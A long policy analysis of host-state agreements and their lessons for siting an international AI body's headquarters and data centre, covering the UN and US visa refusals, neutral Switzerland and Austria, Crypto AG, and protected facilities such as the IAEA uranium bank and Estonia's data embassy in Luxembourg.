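### The Assembly's three days in Geneva

After the United States refused Yasser Arafat a visa in November 1988, the General Assembly voted 151 to 2 to ask Washington to reconsider. The State Department said it saw no basis for changing its decision. On 2 December the Assembly voted 154 to 2 to hold its debate on Palestine in Geneva. Both times only Israel voted with the United States and only Britain abstained. Western European countries and Japan, which usually helped Washington in such votes, supported the move, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Arafat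 U.N. Talk Shifted to Geneva* (1988). The Assembly had not met outside New York since it moved into its permanent headquarters in 1952.

The Assembly moved only one agenda item to Geneva, for 13 to 15 December, and described the step as "without prejudice to normal practice" (United Nations). The Secretary-General estimated the extra cost at $440,700, a little over $1 million in today's money. About a third of the estimate was for one first-class return ticket for each of the 40 poorest members. About 39 staff and 15 security agents were to travel from New York. The UN already had its European headquarters in Geneva, and most members kept missions there (Los Angeles Times, *U.N. Vote Assails U.S. for Barring Arafat*).

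The United States also made the move easy. Its representative said the country did not favour a meeting in Geneva but would not oppose one and would attend. He voted against the resolution because it criticised the visa decision.

Arafat told the Assembly he had never expected his second meeting with it to take place in "the hospitable city of Geneva", according to IPS's *Will Sanctions Undermine 1947 US Treaty with UN?* (2019). The United States opened talks with the PLO that same week, after he clarified his position on terrorism and Israel. In May 1990 the Security Council also went to Geneva to hear him. The UN could get around a visa refusal by moving a meeting, but the United States continued to refuse visas.

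### Speaking by video

In August 2025, the United States refused visas to President Mahmoud Abbas and about 80 other Palestinian officials. The Assembly stayed in New York and voted on 19 September to let Abbas send a recorded speech, which the UN would play in the Assembly Hall. Palestinian representatives could also speak by video link at that month's conference on a two-state solution. The vote was 145 to 5, with 6 abstentions, and Nauru, Palau and Paraguay joined the United States and Israel in voting against (United Nations (2025)). Some observers had expected the Assembly to move its meeting again, and Sharon, in *Can the US legally ban Mahmoud Abbas and the PA*, had thought a partial move to Geneva more likely than a court case.

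The resolution stated that it set no precedent for future general debates. A year later the United States refused Abbas again, and on 17 September 2026 the Assembly allowed another recorded speech. The vote was 152 to 3, with 4 abstentions. A Palestinian representative who was physically present had to introduce the recording. The 2026 resolution also allows recorded statements at other high-level meetings and UN conferences if Palestinian representatives are prevented from taking part, according to China Daily's *UN General Assembly allows Abbas to participate in general debate via video* (2026). Of the five governments that voted no in 2025, only the United States, Israel and Paraguay did so again.

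Regards' *Et si on relocalisait l'ONU ?*, a French opinion piece, mentions one earlier recorded speech, by Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, in 2022. The Assembly had used recordings more widely in 2020, when the pandemic kept nearly every leader at home. Video had become routine by the time the United States refused Abbas, which probably explains much of the difference from 1988, though Regards also blames cowardice.

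Under the Assembly's rules, a member that wants a whole regular session held elsewhere must ask at least 120 days before it opens, and a majority must agree. The State Department announced its 2025 refusals eleven days before the session opened, too late to meet that deadline. Members could still have moved a single debate, as they did in 1988, but they would have had to find rooms in Geneva for a week when dozens of heads of government already planned to be in New York.

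Video is cheaper and faster than a move, but it puts much less pressure on the host. The United States kept Abbas out of the building and away from the private meetings, and it lost no business or prestige to another city. Several governments saw the danger. Russia supported the 2025 resolution but said its vote did not endorse remote or hybrid work at the UN. Iran's representative said the arrangement did not relieve the United States of its duty to issue visas. In 2026 China's representative called it "a temporary remedy", according to Raw Story's *UN rebukes ‘indefensible’ Trump admin move on world stage with near-unanimous vote* (2026). If the Assembly adopts the remedy every September, it will become routine, and the host will lose almost nothing by refusing a visa.

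### What the New York agreement says about leaving

Under section 23 of its agreement with the United States, the UN decides whether to move its headquarters, but section 22 limits its freedom to sell the site if it leaves. If either party requests it, the UN must transfer its land and buildings to the United States. Otherwise, the local government has the next claim, followed by the state government. The UN can look for another buyer only if none of them wants the property, and it still needs American consent to sell. If the United States withholds consent, it must buy the property itself.

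The United States has to pay "the then fair value of the land, buildings and installations". The clause helps the UN a little, because the UN can force the United States to buy six blocks of Manhattan that nobody else may be free to bid for. But disputes over the price go to arbitration under section 21, and the United States could probably block the arbitration. The UN might then have to pay for a new headquarters before receiving anything for the old one.

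Under section 24, the agreement lapses if the UN's seat leaves American territory, except for the provisions needed for "the orderly termination" of the UN's work there and the disposal of its property. Holding a meeting in Geneva doesn't end the agreement, because the seat stays in the United States.

### Two departures from Egypt

The New York agreement doesn't specify how much warning the UN must give. The main legal authority on that question is an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice about the World Health Organization (WHO), whose regional office for the eastern Mediterranean was in Alexandria. After Egypt signed a peace treaty with Israel in March 1979, Arab members of the WHO wanted to move the office to Amman, Jordan. In May 1980, before deciding whether to move it, the WHO's assembly asked the Court about the WHO's 1951 agreement with Egypt.

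Section 37 of that agreement allowed either side to request a revision. If a year of negotiation failed, either side could end the agreement with two years' notice. The WHO's members disagreed about whether this covered a transfer of the office. Some argued that moving an office is not a revision, so the WHO could leave whenever it chose. Others argued that it would have to negotiate first and might have to stay for three years.

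The Court gave its opinion on 20 December 1980. It thought that the question about section 37 was too narrow, and asked instead which rules govern the removal of an office from a host. By twelve votes to one, it advised that the WHO and Egypt had three duties whether or not section 37 applied:

- to consult each other in good faith about whether and how to move the office
- if the WHO decided to move, to negotiate an orderly transfer that did as little harm as possible to its work and to Egypt's interests
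- for the side that wanted the transfer, to give the other reasonable notice.

The Court based these duties on the relationship itself. Egypt had accepted the office and the WHO had worked there for decades, so they owed each other cooperation. The judges looked at the notice periods in other host agreements, and at the twelve months that treaty law requires in some cases, but left the length to the parties.

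The opinion let the WHO choose where to put its office but required it to consult Egypt and give notice before moving. These duties also protect an organization, because a host that wanted it to leave would have to consult and give notice too. The office stayed in Alexandria for about twenty more years, until the WHO moved it within Egypt to Cairo.

The Arab League reacted differently to the same peace treaty. Its members met in Baghdad within days of the signing, suspended Egypt and moved the headquarters from Cairo to Tunis, although the League's founding pact names Cairo as its permanent seat. The League readmitted Egypt in 1989 and returned to Cairo the following year.

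The law on notice probably had little to do with the difference. Most of the League's members were angry with Egypt and wanted to punish it, and Tunisia was willing to take the headquarters. The WHO had members from all over the world, and most of them had no part in the quarrel and had a health programme to protect. Egypt did not give up the peace treaty in either case. An organization can punish a host by leaving only once, and a host that cares enough about its policy will accept the punishment.

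### A seat that follows the money

An International Monetary Fund rule seems to put its host at permanent risk of losing the headquarters. The Fund's founding treaty requires its principal office to be in the territory of the member with the largest quota, the share of the Fund's capital that a member subscribes. That member has always been the United States, so the office is in Washington. In 2017 Christine Lagarde, then managing director, said half-jokingly that the office might be in Beijing in ten years if China and other emerging economies kept growing.

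She was too optimistic about the rule, because the United States can block any change in quotas that would cost it the headquarters. Changing quotas takes 85 per cent of the votes, and the United States has more than 15 per cent. Its quota is about 17 per cent of the total, more than twice as large as any other. It can also block amendments to the rule itself, which ties the headquarters to the member that already has the most influence.

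The founders of an AI body might be tempted to copy it, since the state that pays for the most chips will want them on its own territory. That would give one government both the largest vote and control of the building, the combination that legal protection for international organizations was supposed to prevent.

### Why staff are leaving New York now

The UN is already moving people out of New York, mainly to save money. In May 2025, Secretary-General António Guterres proposed moving posts from expensive cities to cheaper ones, though he admitted that this might cost more at first (Global Issues, *UN chief calls for major reforms to cut costs and improve efficiency*, 2025). That September, he proposed a single payroll team working from New York, Entebbe in Uganda and Nairobi in Kenya. The UN also planned to leave two rented buildings in New York by 2027 (UN News, 2025).

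In October 2026 Guterres asked members to approve further moves from 12 parts of the UN Secretariat, with the largest group going to Nairobi (Global Issues' *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says* (2026)). Across the wider UN system, more than 2,300 positions are moving to cheaper cities, according to People Daily's *Will Gigiri become UN’s biggest operational centre in Global South?*. By late 2025 the UN Population Fund had moved 120 people out of New York, a quarter of its staff there, and UN Women planned to move 160, according to a blog's summary of a news report (XUNICEF News and Views' *UN Staffers Depart Manhattan's Urban Canyons for Kenya's Leafy Capital* (2025)).

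The UN is moving posts out of Geneva as well as New York, so US visa refusals don't explain the moves. The blog connects them with cuts in American funding. The United States has therefore helped push UN jobs out of New York by paying less.

The proposals that do respond to visa refusals are much vaguer. In November 2026 Russia's foreign ministry repeated an offer to move the UN headquarters to Sochi, citing numerous American violations, according to the Russian news site Moskva 24. Regards calls for a more neutral place that respects international cooperation, but does not name one. After low attendance in September 2026, Bociurkiw suggested moving the annual gathering of leaders to Geneva. None seems to have come to a vote. Sochi is an especially weak candidate because Russia, like the United States, has powerful enemies and a Security Council veto, and many members would trust it even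 less to grant their visas.

The cost-driven moves could still matter later, because an organization with large offices in Nairobi, Geneva and Vienna could leave New York more easily than one with nearly all its staff in Manhattan. Payroll clerks are easy to move, but as long as ambassadors, the General Assembly and the Security Council stay in New York, the United States can still decide which ministers reach them.

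### When a host would believe the threat

A host will take a threat to leave seriously only if the members have the votes to carry it out. UN members have had the votes for small steps, but the 152 votes for a recorded speech are poor evidence of support for a permanent move, because governments gave up almost nothing by casting them. A new headquarters would require very large spending, and the UN Charter requires a two-thirds majority on budgetary questions. Many small states would also have to close or rebuild what may be one of their few missions abroad.

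Money is the UN's greater weakness. In July 2026 its controller said that cash for the regular budget would run out after August unless members paid more, and that American arrears could reach about $1.8 billion by the end of the year, according to Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026). Arrears of that size would exceed half of a year's regular budget. For 2026 the UN sought authority to spend up to $181.8 million on the one-time costs of abolishing and relocating posts, according to the United Nations' *Revised estimates relating to the proposed programme budget for 2026* (2025). That would cover changes to only part of the Secretariat. American arrears are one reason the UN can't afford to carry out a threat to leave the United States.

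The organization also needs somewhere to go. In 1988 Geneva had a hall, hotels and a government that would admit Arafat, and in 1979 Tunisia offered the Arab League a new home. A host can easily ignore a threat to move if there is no named city or draft host agreement. Negotiating that agreement early would help, because it would show the present host that the members had begun preparing to leave.

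How easily an organization can move depends just as much on what it owns. Diplomats can meet in another city, and the League could work wherever it found offices. ITER cannot move its half-built reactor out of Provence, so France can be fairly sure that ITER will stay. An AI body would be somewhere in between. It could quickly send a copy of its model weights abroad, but to use them it would need a second data centre with enough chips and electricity, which could take years to build.

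The duty to give notice would make this worse. An AI body that followed the 1980 opinion would have to tell its host that it was thinking of leaving and then negotiate the details, perhaps for a year or more. During that time the host would still control the machines and would know it was about to lose them. The body would therefore need a working copy of its most important systems elsewhere before it gave notice.

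## What Switzerland and Austria offer as neutral hosts

Governments that distrust a powerful host often turn to Geneva or Vienna. Switzerland and Austria are small, wealthy and permanently neutral, and they have hosted international organizations for generations. They offer cheap buildings and good treaty terms, and they have recently been more willing than the United States to admit people they dislike. But larger states can put pressure on them, and one of them secretly helped a larger state spy on others.

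### What permanent neutrality requires

A permanently neutral state commits itself under international law to stay out of every future war between other states. The commitment can come from a treaty or from the state's own declaration. According to *Operation RUBICON* (2023), a law article on Swiss neutrality, it also limits the state in peacetime, because the state may not accept obligations that would conflict with neutrality once a war began. For example, it may not join a military alliance.

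The great European powers recognised Swiss neutrality in 1815, according to the Swiss government's *Switzerland’s policy of neutrality*. Austria became neutral in 1955 as part of the negotiations that ended its occupation after the Second World War. In a memorandum signed in Moscow that April, it agreed to practise neutrality as Switzerland did (Austria-Forum's *Neutralität*). In October it promised in a constitutional law never to join a military alliance or allow foreign military bases on its territory.

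FDFA's *Neutrality* (2026), a Swiss foreign ministry page, lists the main duties of a neutral state. The state may not fight in a war, give either side military support or let either side use its territory. It must treat both sides equally when private companies export military equipment. These rules don't apply to civil wars or to operations that the UN Security Council has authorised.

None of these duties concerns visas, electricity or an organization's immunity. They also leave a neutral state free to take sides politically and economically. Switzerland largely adopted the European Union's sanctions on Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, as the Swiss Federal Council's *Neutrality Initiative* acknowledges. On 27 September 2026 about 70 per cent of Swiss voters, and a majority in every canton, rejected a proposal to forbid most sanctions on states at war unless the UN had adopted them.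 Foreign Minister Ignazio Cassis said Switzerland could go on deciding about sanctions case by case, according to Xinhua's *Swiss voters reject initiative to tighten constitutional neutrality* (2026). An organization that chooses Switzerland for its even-handedness is therefore relying mostly on policy, which a government can change much more easily than a treaty.

A host's neutrality could cause problems for an AI body. If two of its members went to war and one used the body's models for military planning, the other might demand that the host stop this use because the computers were on neutral territory. The rules on neutrality date from 1907, and according to the Swiss government's page, how they apply to the digital world is an open question.

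### Swiss law and money

The Swiss Federal Assembly's *Host State Act* (2007) lets the Federal Council, Switzerland's cabinet, grant privileges and immunities to 13 kinds of institution. These can include inviolable premises and archives, immunity from legal process and exemption from Swiss entry rules. The Federal Council can conclude the necessary treaty itself, after consulting the cantons concerned.

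Under the Swiss act, an institution must be active in Switzerland and in international relations, have non-profit and internationally useful purposes, and have a presence that is "of special interest to Switzerland". An AI body that sold access to its models would have to show that it wasn't seeking a profit. A looser partnership without a treaty might still qualify as an "other international body", but only as an exception. International non-governmental organizations can get money under the act but no immunities.

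The act is less reassuring about how protection ends, because it lets the Federal Council revoke an organization's privileges or cancel the agreement if the Council finds that the organization has abused those privileges. The act doesn't require anyone else to rule first, though it leaves rights under international law unchanged. An AI body would be much safer with a treaty that sent accusations of abuse to arbitrators.

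Switzerland also offers organizations interest-free loans for their buildings, repayable over up to 50 years. For the International Organization for Migration's new headquarters, the federal government is lending CHF 44.7 million on these terms and the canton of Geneva is contributing CHF 21.6 million. Together they cover about two thirds of the cost, according to Immo-Invest's *Parliament approves new IOM headquarters in Geneva*.

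Geneva has 43 international organizations, according to FDFA's *The Federal Council is strengthening International Geneva's position*. In June 2025 the Swiss Federal Council announced CHF 269 million to support them until 2029. The package has four main parts:

- CHF 21.5 million for urgent help in 2025
- CHF 130.4 million for 2026 to 2029
- a 50-year interest-free loan of CHF 78 million to maintain and renovate four buildings
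- the suspension of loan repayments in 2025 and 2026, worth about CHF 19.5 million a year according to FDFA's *Federal measures for International Geneva*.

More than two fifths of the total is loans and suspended repayments, not new grants. The FDFA attributed the package to cuts in members' contributions and stronger competition from other locations. The UN is moving posts out of expensive cities, including Geneva, so Switzerland is paying partly to keep what it already hosts. The whole package would cover only a small part of the cost of a large AI data centre.

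### The terms in Vienna

Austria's best-known offer is the Vienna International Centre, a complex of office towers it built for the UN and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA has been in Vienna since 1957, and its headquarters agreement dates from that year. The centre also houses the preparatory commission for the nuclear test-ban treaty, which runs a worldwide network of stations that detect nuclear explosions.

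Under its 1997 agreement with Austria, the test-ban commission pays rent of one Austrian schilling a year, worth about seven euro cents. Austria also agreed to spend up to 30 million schillings, or roughly €2.2 million, adapting the offices.

The rest of the agreement would be more valuable to an AI body than the cheap rent. The commission can install its own computers and communication links without a special licence or having to use an Austrian network. It can run laboratories and other technical facilities away from its main site if it needs them to work efficiently. Austria must help it obtain suitable premises, which then count as part of the protected headquarters. If a facility could endanger health or safety, the commission and the Austrian authorities must agree on safeguards. The agreement bars Austria from intercepting official communications, expressly including those sent by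 computer.

The Vienna agreement also fixes several weaknesses in the UN's agreement with the United States. It gives experts on mission, and anyone the commission invites on official business, the same right of entry as delegates and officials. Visas are free, and Austria must issue them as quickly as possible, though again without a fixed deadline. These rights apply whether or not Austria has diplomatic relations with the visitor's country. The only checks the travel article expressly preserves are proof of status and health rules, and Austria attached no security reservation like the one Congress adopted in 1947.

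Police and firefighters may presume consent to enter in a fire or life-threatening emergency, but must leave as soon as the head of the commission asks them to.

The arbitration clause is probably the biggest improvement. In 1988 the United States kept a tribunal from forming by not naming its arbitrator. In Vienna, if one side hasn't named an arbitrator six months after the other has, the president of the International Court of Justice can appoint one. If talks over an alleged abuse of the commission's privileges fail, the dispute goes to the same tribunal, so Austria can't simply revoke those privileges. Austria also can't end the agreement alone. The agreement lapses if both sides agree, if the commission leaves the country, or after the permanent test-ban organization holds its first conference.

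Electricity is still a problem. If supplies fail, Austria must give the commission almost the same equal treatment that the United States must give the UN in New York, and that promise would be just as hard to apply to a large data centre. Austria must also take steps to keep the commission's work from being harmed.

### Admitting Russian politicians

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) has been a test of how neutral hosts treat unwelcome visitors. It is based in Vienna and has 57 participating states, including Russia, Ukraine and the United States. Lawyers dispute whether it is an international organization because it has no founding treaty, but it has a headquarters agreement with Austria.

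The OSCE's Parliamentary Assembly planned to meet in Vienna on 23 and 24 February 2023, a year after Russia invaded Ukraine. The Russian delegates were under EU sanctions, which Austria applies as an EU member. The Austrian news site Vindobona reported in *Austria Obligated to Grant Visas Says OSCE* that 81 parliamentarians from 20 countries had asked Austria to keep the Russians out. The leaders of the Helsinki Commission, a US government body that follows the OSCE, asked Austria to reconsider, and some EU governments reportedly pressed it privately (Vindobona's *Austria Stuck in a Dilemma at the OSCE* (2023)).

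Austria issued the visas. Foreign Minister Alexander Schallenberg said that Vienna hosted about 40 international organizations and that international law required Austria to admit their members' delegations, according to TASS's *It's a must* (2023). The Parliamentary Assembly agreed that the headquarters agreement left Austria no discretion. Schallenberg also wanted to keep channels to Moscow open (Jamaica Observer's *Neutral Austria under pressure to get tougher on Russia* (2023)).

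Austria had said it would admit 18 Russian deputies for an OSCE meeting in Vienna, according to RFE/RL's *Lawmakers Chide Austria For Granting Visas To Russian Deputies For OSCE Meeting*. Birchard and Hudoon (2023) reported in *Ukrainians outraged as Russian lawmakers join Vienna talks* that six deputies came with three staff, and that Ukraine and Lithuania boycotted the talks.

Poland had done the opposite a few months earlier. As chair of the OSCE in 2022, it hosted the annual meeting of foreign ministers in Łódź that December but refused to admit Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, saying that delegations should not include people under EU sanctions (Liechtenstein, *Poland to Ban Russian Foreign Minister Lavrov from Attending OSCE Ministerial Council*, 2022). Russia took part with a smaller delegation (DW, *Russia bristles as OSCE convenes without Lavrov in Poland*, 2022).

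Poland's reason for refusing Lavrov was weak, because EU law didn't require the refusal. Lavrov's assets were frozen, but his entry on the EU's sanctions list expressly left him free to travel to the EU, as Russia pointed out in a statement that the OSCE (2022) circulated. Russia noted in another statement to the OSCE that even for people with a travel ban, under EU rules governments "may grant exemptions" for intergovernmental meetings, including those hosted by the country that chairs the OSCE.

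But it didn't require Poland to admit him either. "May" makes admission optional, and Poland was hosting a single meeting, not the organization's headquarters. Poland's duty as chair to include every participating state was mainly political. Austria had a treaty duty, and the EU's travel bans expressly don't apply where a member state has legal obligations as the OSCE's host. Austria could therefore admit the Russians without breaking EU law, and refusing them would probably have broken its headquarters agreement.

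The legal duty explains much of the difference between Austria and Poland, but not all of it. The United States has a similar duty in New York and still refuses delegates. Switzerland is a closer comparison with Poland, because it chaired the OSCE in 2026 and hosted that year's ministers' meeting in Lugano. Cassis promised in February that Lavrov could travel there, and cited a July 2025 visit by Valentina Matviyenko, the speaker of the upper house of Russia's parliament (Ukrainska Pravda's *Switzerland promises Russian Foreign Minister Lavrov unhindered travel to OSCE ministerial meeting* (2026)). Switzerland applied most of the same sanctions as Poland but used its discretion to let him in.

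Lavrov stayed away anyway. He had also missed the 2025 meeting in Vienna, according to Kommersant. His deputy, Alexander Grushko, led the Russian delegation in Lugano on 3 and 4 December 2026, and the Swiss government said afterwards that the meeting had kept space open for dialogue (RIA Novosti).

Russia has still complained about Austria. On 1 February 2023, three weeks before the parliamentarians met, Gavrilov (2023) accused Austria of not issuing visas to members of Russia's delegation, including permanent staff, in *Statement by Mr. Konstantin Gavrilov*. Russia has an obvious interest in making such complaints, but they suggest that a host can admit a few well-known visitors while delaying visas for the people who do the daily work.

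### How Russia sees the two hosts

Russia put Switzerland and every EU member, including Austria, on its list of unfriendly countries in March 2022. In September 2025 Russian foreign minister Sergey Lavrov told his Swiss counterpart, Ignazio Cassis, that Switzerland had lost its reputation as a neutral and respected mediator, according to ANKASAM's *Lavrov meets Swiss foreign minister at UNGA*.

Yet Russia was willing to negotiate with Ukraine in Geneva in February 2026. The United States led those talks and Switzerland took no active part, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss foreign minister ‘cautiously optimistic’ ahead of Geneva Ukraine talks*. A government that rejects a country as a mediator may still accept it as a place to meet, since a meeting mainly requires safe passage and a secure room. Leaving powerful software in that country for years would require much more trust.

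### Spies in Vienna and the Crypto AG affair

Vienna has long attracted spies, partly because so many organizations and diplomats work there. Another reason is that for decades Austrian law punished secret intelligence work only if it harmed Austria, so foreign agents who spied on organizations in Vienna could often avoid prosecution. In 2024, after the arrest of a former Austrian intelligence official suspected of spying for Russia, the justice minister proposed extending the offence to spying on international organizations. An AI body would want such a law in force before it brought model weights to Vienna.

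The intelligence services were involved in the worst known case in Switzerland. Crypto AG, a company in the canton of Zug, sold cipher machines to more than 120 governments. *Operation RUBICON* describes how the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and West Germany's foreign intelligence service secretly bought the company in 1970. Crypto AG made secure machines for a few trusted countries and rigged ones for the rest. Customers believed they were buying from a neutral country, but the United States could read their messages. During the 1978 peace talks at Camp David, for example, it read Egypt's communications with other Arab states.

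The Germans left in the early 1990s, and the CIA continued until 2018. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry found in 2020 that Swiss intelligence had known since 1993 that foreign services were behind the company, and had benefited from knowing how to break the machines' codes. The political leadership officially learned of the cooperation only at the end of 2019, though a CIA history says a former minister knew, which he denied. The inquiry couldn't reconstruct everything because the intelligence services had destroyed files.

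*Operation RUBICON* concludes that Switzerland probably did not break the law of neutrality. It might have if Crypto AG had supplied or serviced rigged machines for Yugoslavia around the 1999 Kosovo war or for Iraq around the 2003 invasion, but the article considers this unlikely. This conclusion gives an organization little reassurance, because it means a neutral state can help one side spy in peacetime without violating its neutrality. An AI body's members would therefore need to inspect its hardware and software themselves, wherever the supplier was based.

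### Economic pressure from larger states

Small economies that depend on trade find it hard to resist a much larger partner. In August 2025 the United States imposed a 39 per cent tariff on many Swiss goods. By November Switzerland had agreed a deal under which the rate would fall to 15 per cent and Swiss companies would invest $200 billion in the United States. The dispute did not involve Geneva's organizations, but a government that needed a tariff cut that badly could have been tempted to offer help with an organization on its territory.

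Austria has more protection because the EU negotiates trade for all its members and had secured a 15 per cent rate in July. But Austria has less freedom because it must apply sanctions that the EU adopts.

Chip supply is an even more direct weakness for an AI body. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited exports of advanced AI chips to most of the world. The 18 allies it exempted did not include Switzerland or Austria. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, before exporters had to comply. A similar rule could stop a data centre in either country from expanding, however well the host behaved.

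### Their present role in AI diplomacy

Geneva already hosts much of the world's diplomacy on AI. The UN's International Telecommunication Union holds its annual AI for Good summit there. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly chose Geneva to host the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, and New York to host the second in 2027. Governments also discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Switzerland offered to host a later summit in the series, which is due to take place in Geneva in 2027. As OSCE chair, Switzerland also planned talks on what AI could contribute to cybersecurity (FDFA (2025)).

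Austria has concentrated on autonomous weapons. It sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on them in 2023 and held an international conference on the subject in Vienna in April 2024.

All of this is discussion, and neither country hosts an international body that trains advanced AI. Switzerland hosts CERN but is not in the EU, and it may be left out of the "CERN for AI" that the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, promised in 2025. A spokeswoman said the initiative was normally for EU countries and that the name was symbolic. Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe’s ‘CERN for AI’* also reports that the project would use several sites, not one headquarters. Switzerland has experience with large computers, including one that ranked seventh in the world at the time.

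### Whether a small host is safer

The best argument for a small host is that it has little to gain from taking control of an organization and a lot to lose. If Switzerland raided one organization in Geneva, the other 42 would doubt their own protection, and Switzerland would risk a role it spends hundreds of millions of francs to keep. A small state also has fewer enemies whose delegates it wants to exclude. Geneva received Yasser Arafat in 1988, and Austria and Switzerland both supported Ukraine but were still willing to admit Russians under sanctions.

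This argument is weaker for an AI body than for an ordinary secretariat. A small state would gain little by seizing the UN's records, but a copy of the most capable models could give it abilities it couldn't afford to develop. The state would probably struggle to use them openly, because the other members could cut off its chips and its trade.

The more serious objection is that a small host may give in to a larger state. The United States could read the messages of Crypto AG's customers without threatening Switzerland, because some Swiss officials saw an advantage in keeping quiet. Larger states can also press a host with tariffs and chip controls. A clause that lets the host refuse foreign demands is of little use if the consequences of refusing are too severe.

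Switzerland and Austria therefore seem well suited to hosting an AI body's meetings, staff and inspectors, who mainly need visas and a government that leaves them alone. The two countries are a less obvious choice for its only data centre, because the chips would still come from abroad and the host would have to protect the model weights from much stronger states.

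## Agreements that protect machines, data and nuclear fuel on a host's soil

Most host agreements were designed for offices. A few newer ones protect things the host could gain from taking or switching off: reactor fuel in Kazakhstan, a weather centre's supercomputers in Italy, and Estonian and Red Cross servers in Luxembourg. These agreements are better models for an AI data centre than the UN's agreement with the United States. Two older ventures, a French uranium plant and a bank-messaging company, show what can happen to outsiders without such protection.

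### The uranium reserve in Kazakhstan

The IAEA, the nuclear agency based in Vienna, keeps 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, the basic ingredient of most reactor fuel, in the eastern Kazakh city of Oskemen. The whole stock would fill the core of one large reactor, according to Jawerth's article for the agency, *Fully Stocked and Operational*. A member state can buy some if exceptional events cut off its supply and it can't get uranium any other way. The buyer needs a comprehensive inspection agreement with the IAEA and must have no compliance issues before the agency's board.

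The IAEA owns the uranium and the 60 cylinders that hold it. The Ulba Metallurgical Plant, a Kazakh company, owns the warehouse and runs the storage site, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA and Russia agree on transit for LEU Bank*. The Republic of Kazakhstan's *On the ratification of the Agreement* (2016) contains the text of the 2015 host agreement. The IAEA pays one euro a year for storage, and Kazakhstan pays for the electricity, heating and local staff.

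Kazakhstan has promised not to search, requisition, confiscate or otherwise interfere with the uranium. Normally nobody may have access to it without the consent of the IAEA's director general, but the agreement makes exceptions for:

- Kazakh regulators carrying out inspections
- the plant's workers doing their contracted job
- Kazakh action in an emergency, or when one threatens.

These exceptions cover most of the reasons a host might give for going in. The plant must record each visit and report it to the IAEA. The agency can also put its own locks and seals on the uranium, install monitoring equipment and send in its staff, though Kazakhstan may escort them. It would probably learn quickly if someone took a cylinder, but it couldn't stop them. According to Power Technology, Kazakhstan's national guard protects the site, so the soldiers around the uranium answer to the host rather than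 to the IAEA, which owns it.

Kazakh law applies to the store, much as French safety law applies to the ITER reactor. But Kazakhstan must bring its rules into line with the IAEA's safety and security standards, and the agency can send missions to check. This gives the Kazakh regulator much less discretion than ITER's treaty gives the French one. Kazakhstan must also ensure that the store always has a licensed operator, and that someone takes over the operator's duties if it fails. It therefore couldn't lawfully shut the store just by withdrawing a licence.

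The agreement's duration is less secure. It runs for ten years from 31 January 2017, then renews automatically for another ten unless one side gives at least a year's notice. Kazakhstan can decline to renew without giving a reason, and the IAEA would then have to pay to move the uranium abroad. Kazakhstan pays only if its own breach causes the move. Arbitrators settle disputes, and the president of the International Court of Justice can fill an empty seat on the tribunal after six months.

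### Moving the uranium through Russia or China

Kazakhstan is landlocked, so the IAEA can't get fuel to a buyer with the host agreement alone. It signed transit agreements with Russia in June 2015 and with China in April 2017. Both countries promised safe passage for the uranium in either direction.

So far all the cylinders seem to have come by the Russian route. In 2019 the French company Orano shipped 32 cylinders to Russia, and from there they went by rail to the store. According to Jawerth, the journey took over four weeks. The other 28 came by train from Russia, where a plant had enriched Kazakh uranium.

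These deliveries tested the transit arrangements when every government involved wanted the project to succeed. By August 2024 no state had asked for any of the uranium, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* (2024), so nobody had tested the arrangements for shipping fuel out to a country that needs it. If Ukraine needed fuel during its war with Russia, for example, it could hardly rely on Russian trains, and the IAEA would have to use the Chinese route.

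Russian-led troops entered Kazakhstan during violent unrest in January 2022, about two years after the store was filled, and there seem to be no reports that anyone interfered with the uranium. But Kazakhstan had little reason to take the fuel, because it is the world's largest producer of natural uranium and had no nuclear power station that could use the fuel.

### A weather centre with its seat in Britain and its computers in Italy

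The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, an intergovernmental organization, has its headquarters in Reading, England. Its supercomputers used to be there too, but its members chose Bologna for the next generation. The centre signed an agreement with Italy on 22 June 2017, and the Italian cabinet approved it a week later, according to the Italian Foreign Ministry's *ECMWF data centre in Bologna* (2017). The Italian Parliament's ratification text puts the cost to Italy at €4 million a year from 2019.

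Italy provided the building. The centre operates the computers, which the French company Atos supplied under a service contract worth more than €80 million. A protocol among the members protects the centre's archives and property in Britain and Italy, and the 2017 agreement deals specifically with the Italian premises.

Because the organization is split between two countries, neither host controls all of it. Britain can create difficulties for the staff in Reading, but it can't switch off the computers, which are in Italy. Italy controls the site's electricity supply, local permits and access roads, and could stop the forecasts by itself because there are no backup computers in England.

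Italy has some reason to keep the power on for everyone at the site, because the complex also has a large supercomputer that the Italian government and the European Commission helped pay for, according to Regione Emilia-Romagna's *I centri di ricerca del Tecnopolo*. A promise like the one in New York, of equal treatment in a shortage, would therefore be worth more in Bologna, where the host has a comparable machine to keep running.

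The arrangement survived Britain's departure from the European Union in 2020. The centre isn't an EU body, so Britain remained a member and kept the headquarters. The centre opened another office in Bonn for its EU work. Neither Britain nor Italy is known to have used its position as host against the centre, and no crisis has tested Italy's promises.

The move to Bologna took about five years, even with everyone cooperating. The members chose the city in 2017, and the old computers in Reading kept running until the new ones took over the daily forecasts in October 2022. An AI body that was quarrelling with its host couldn't count on keeping its old machines for that long. The centre trains its own AI models for weather forecasting, but it publishes their weights, so nobody has any reason to steal them.

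### Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg

Estonia suffered large cyberattacks in 2007 and later looked for a safe place abroad for copies of its most important records. In June 2017 it signed the first data embassy agreement, under which Luxembourg hosts Estonian data with protection like an embassy's. The servers, in Betzdorf, hold the land, population and business registers and the state gazette, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Digital embassies get a global rulebook in WEF and Bain white paper* (2026).

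Luxembourg's government owns the data centre, while Estonia owns and runs the equipment in its part. Estonia's Information System Authority is responsible for security (OECD OPSI). The treaty is short, and the Luxembourg Chamber of Deputies' *Projet de loi No 7185* (2017) contains its text and the government's commentary.

- Article 2 requires Luxembourg to provide the space "in full working condition" for an agreed rent and to let Estonia's representative in.
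- Article 3 makes the space inviolable. Officials need Estonia's approval to enter, but can presume it in a fire or another emergency that needs immediate action.
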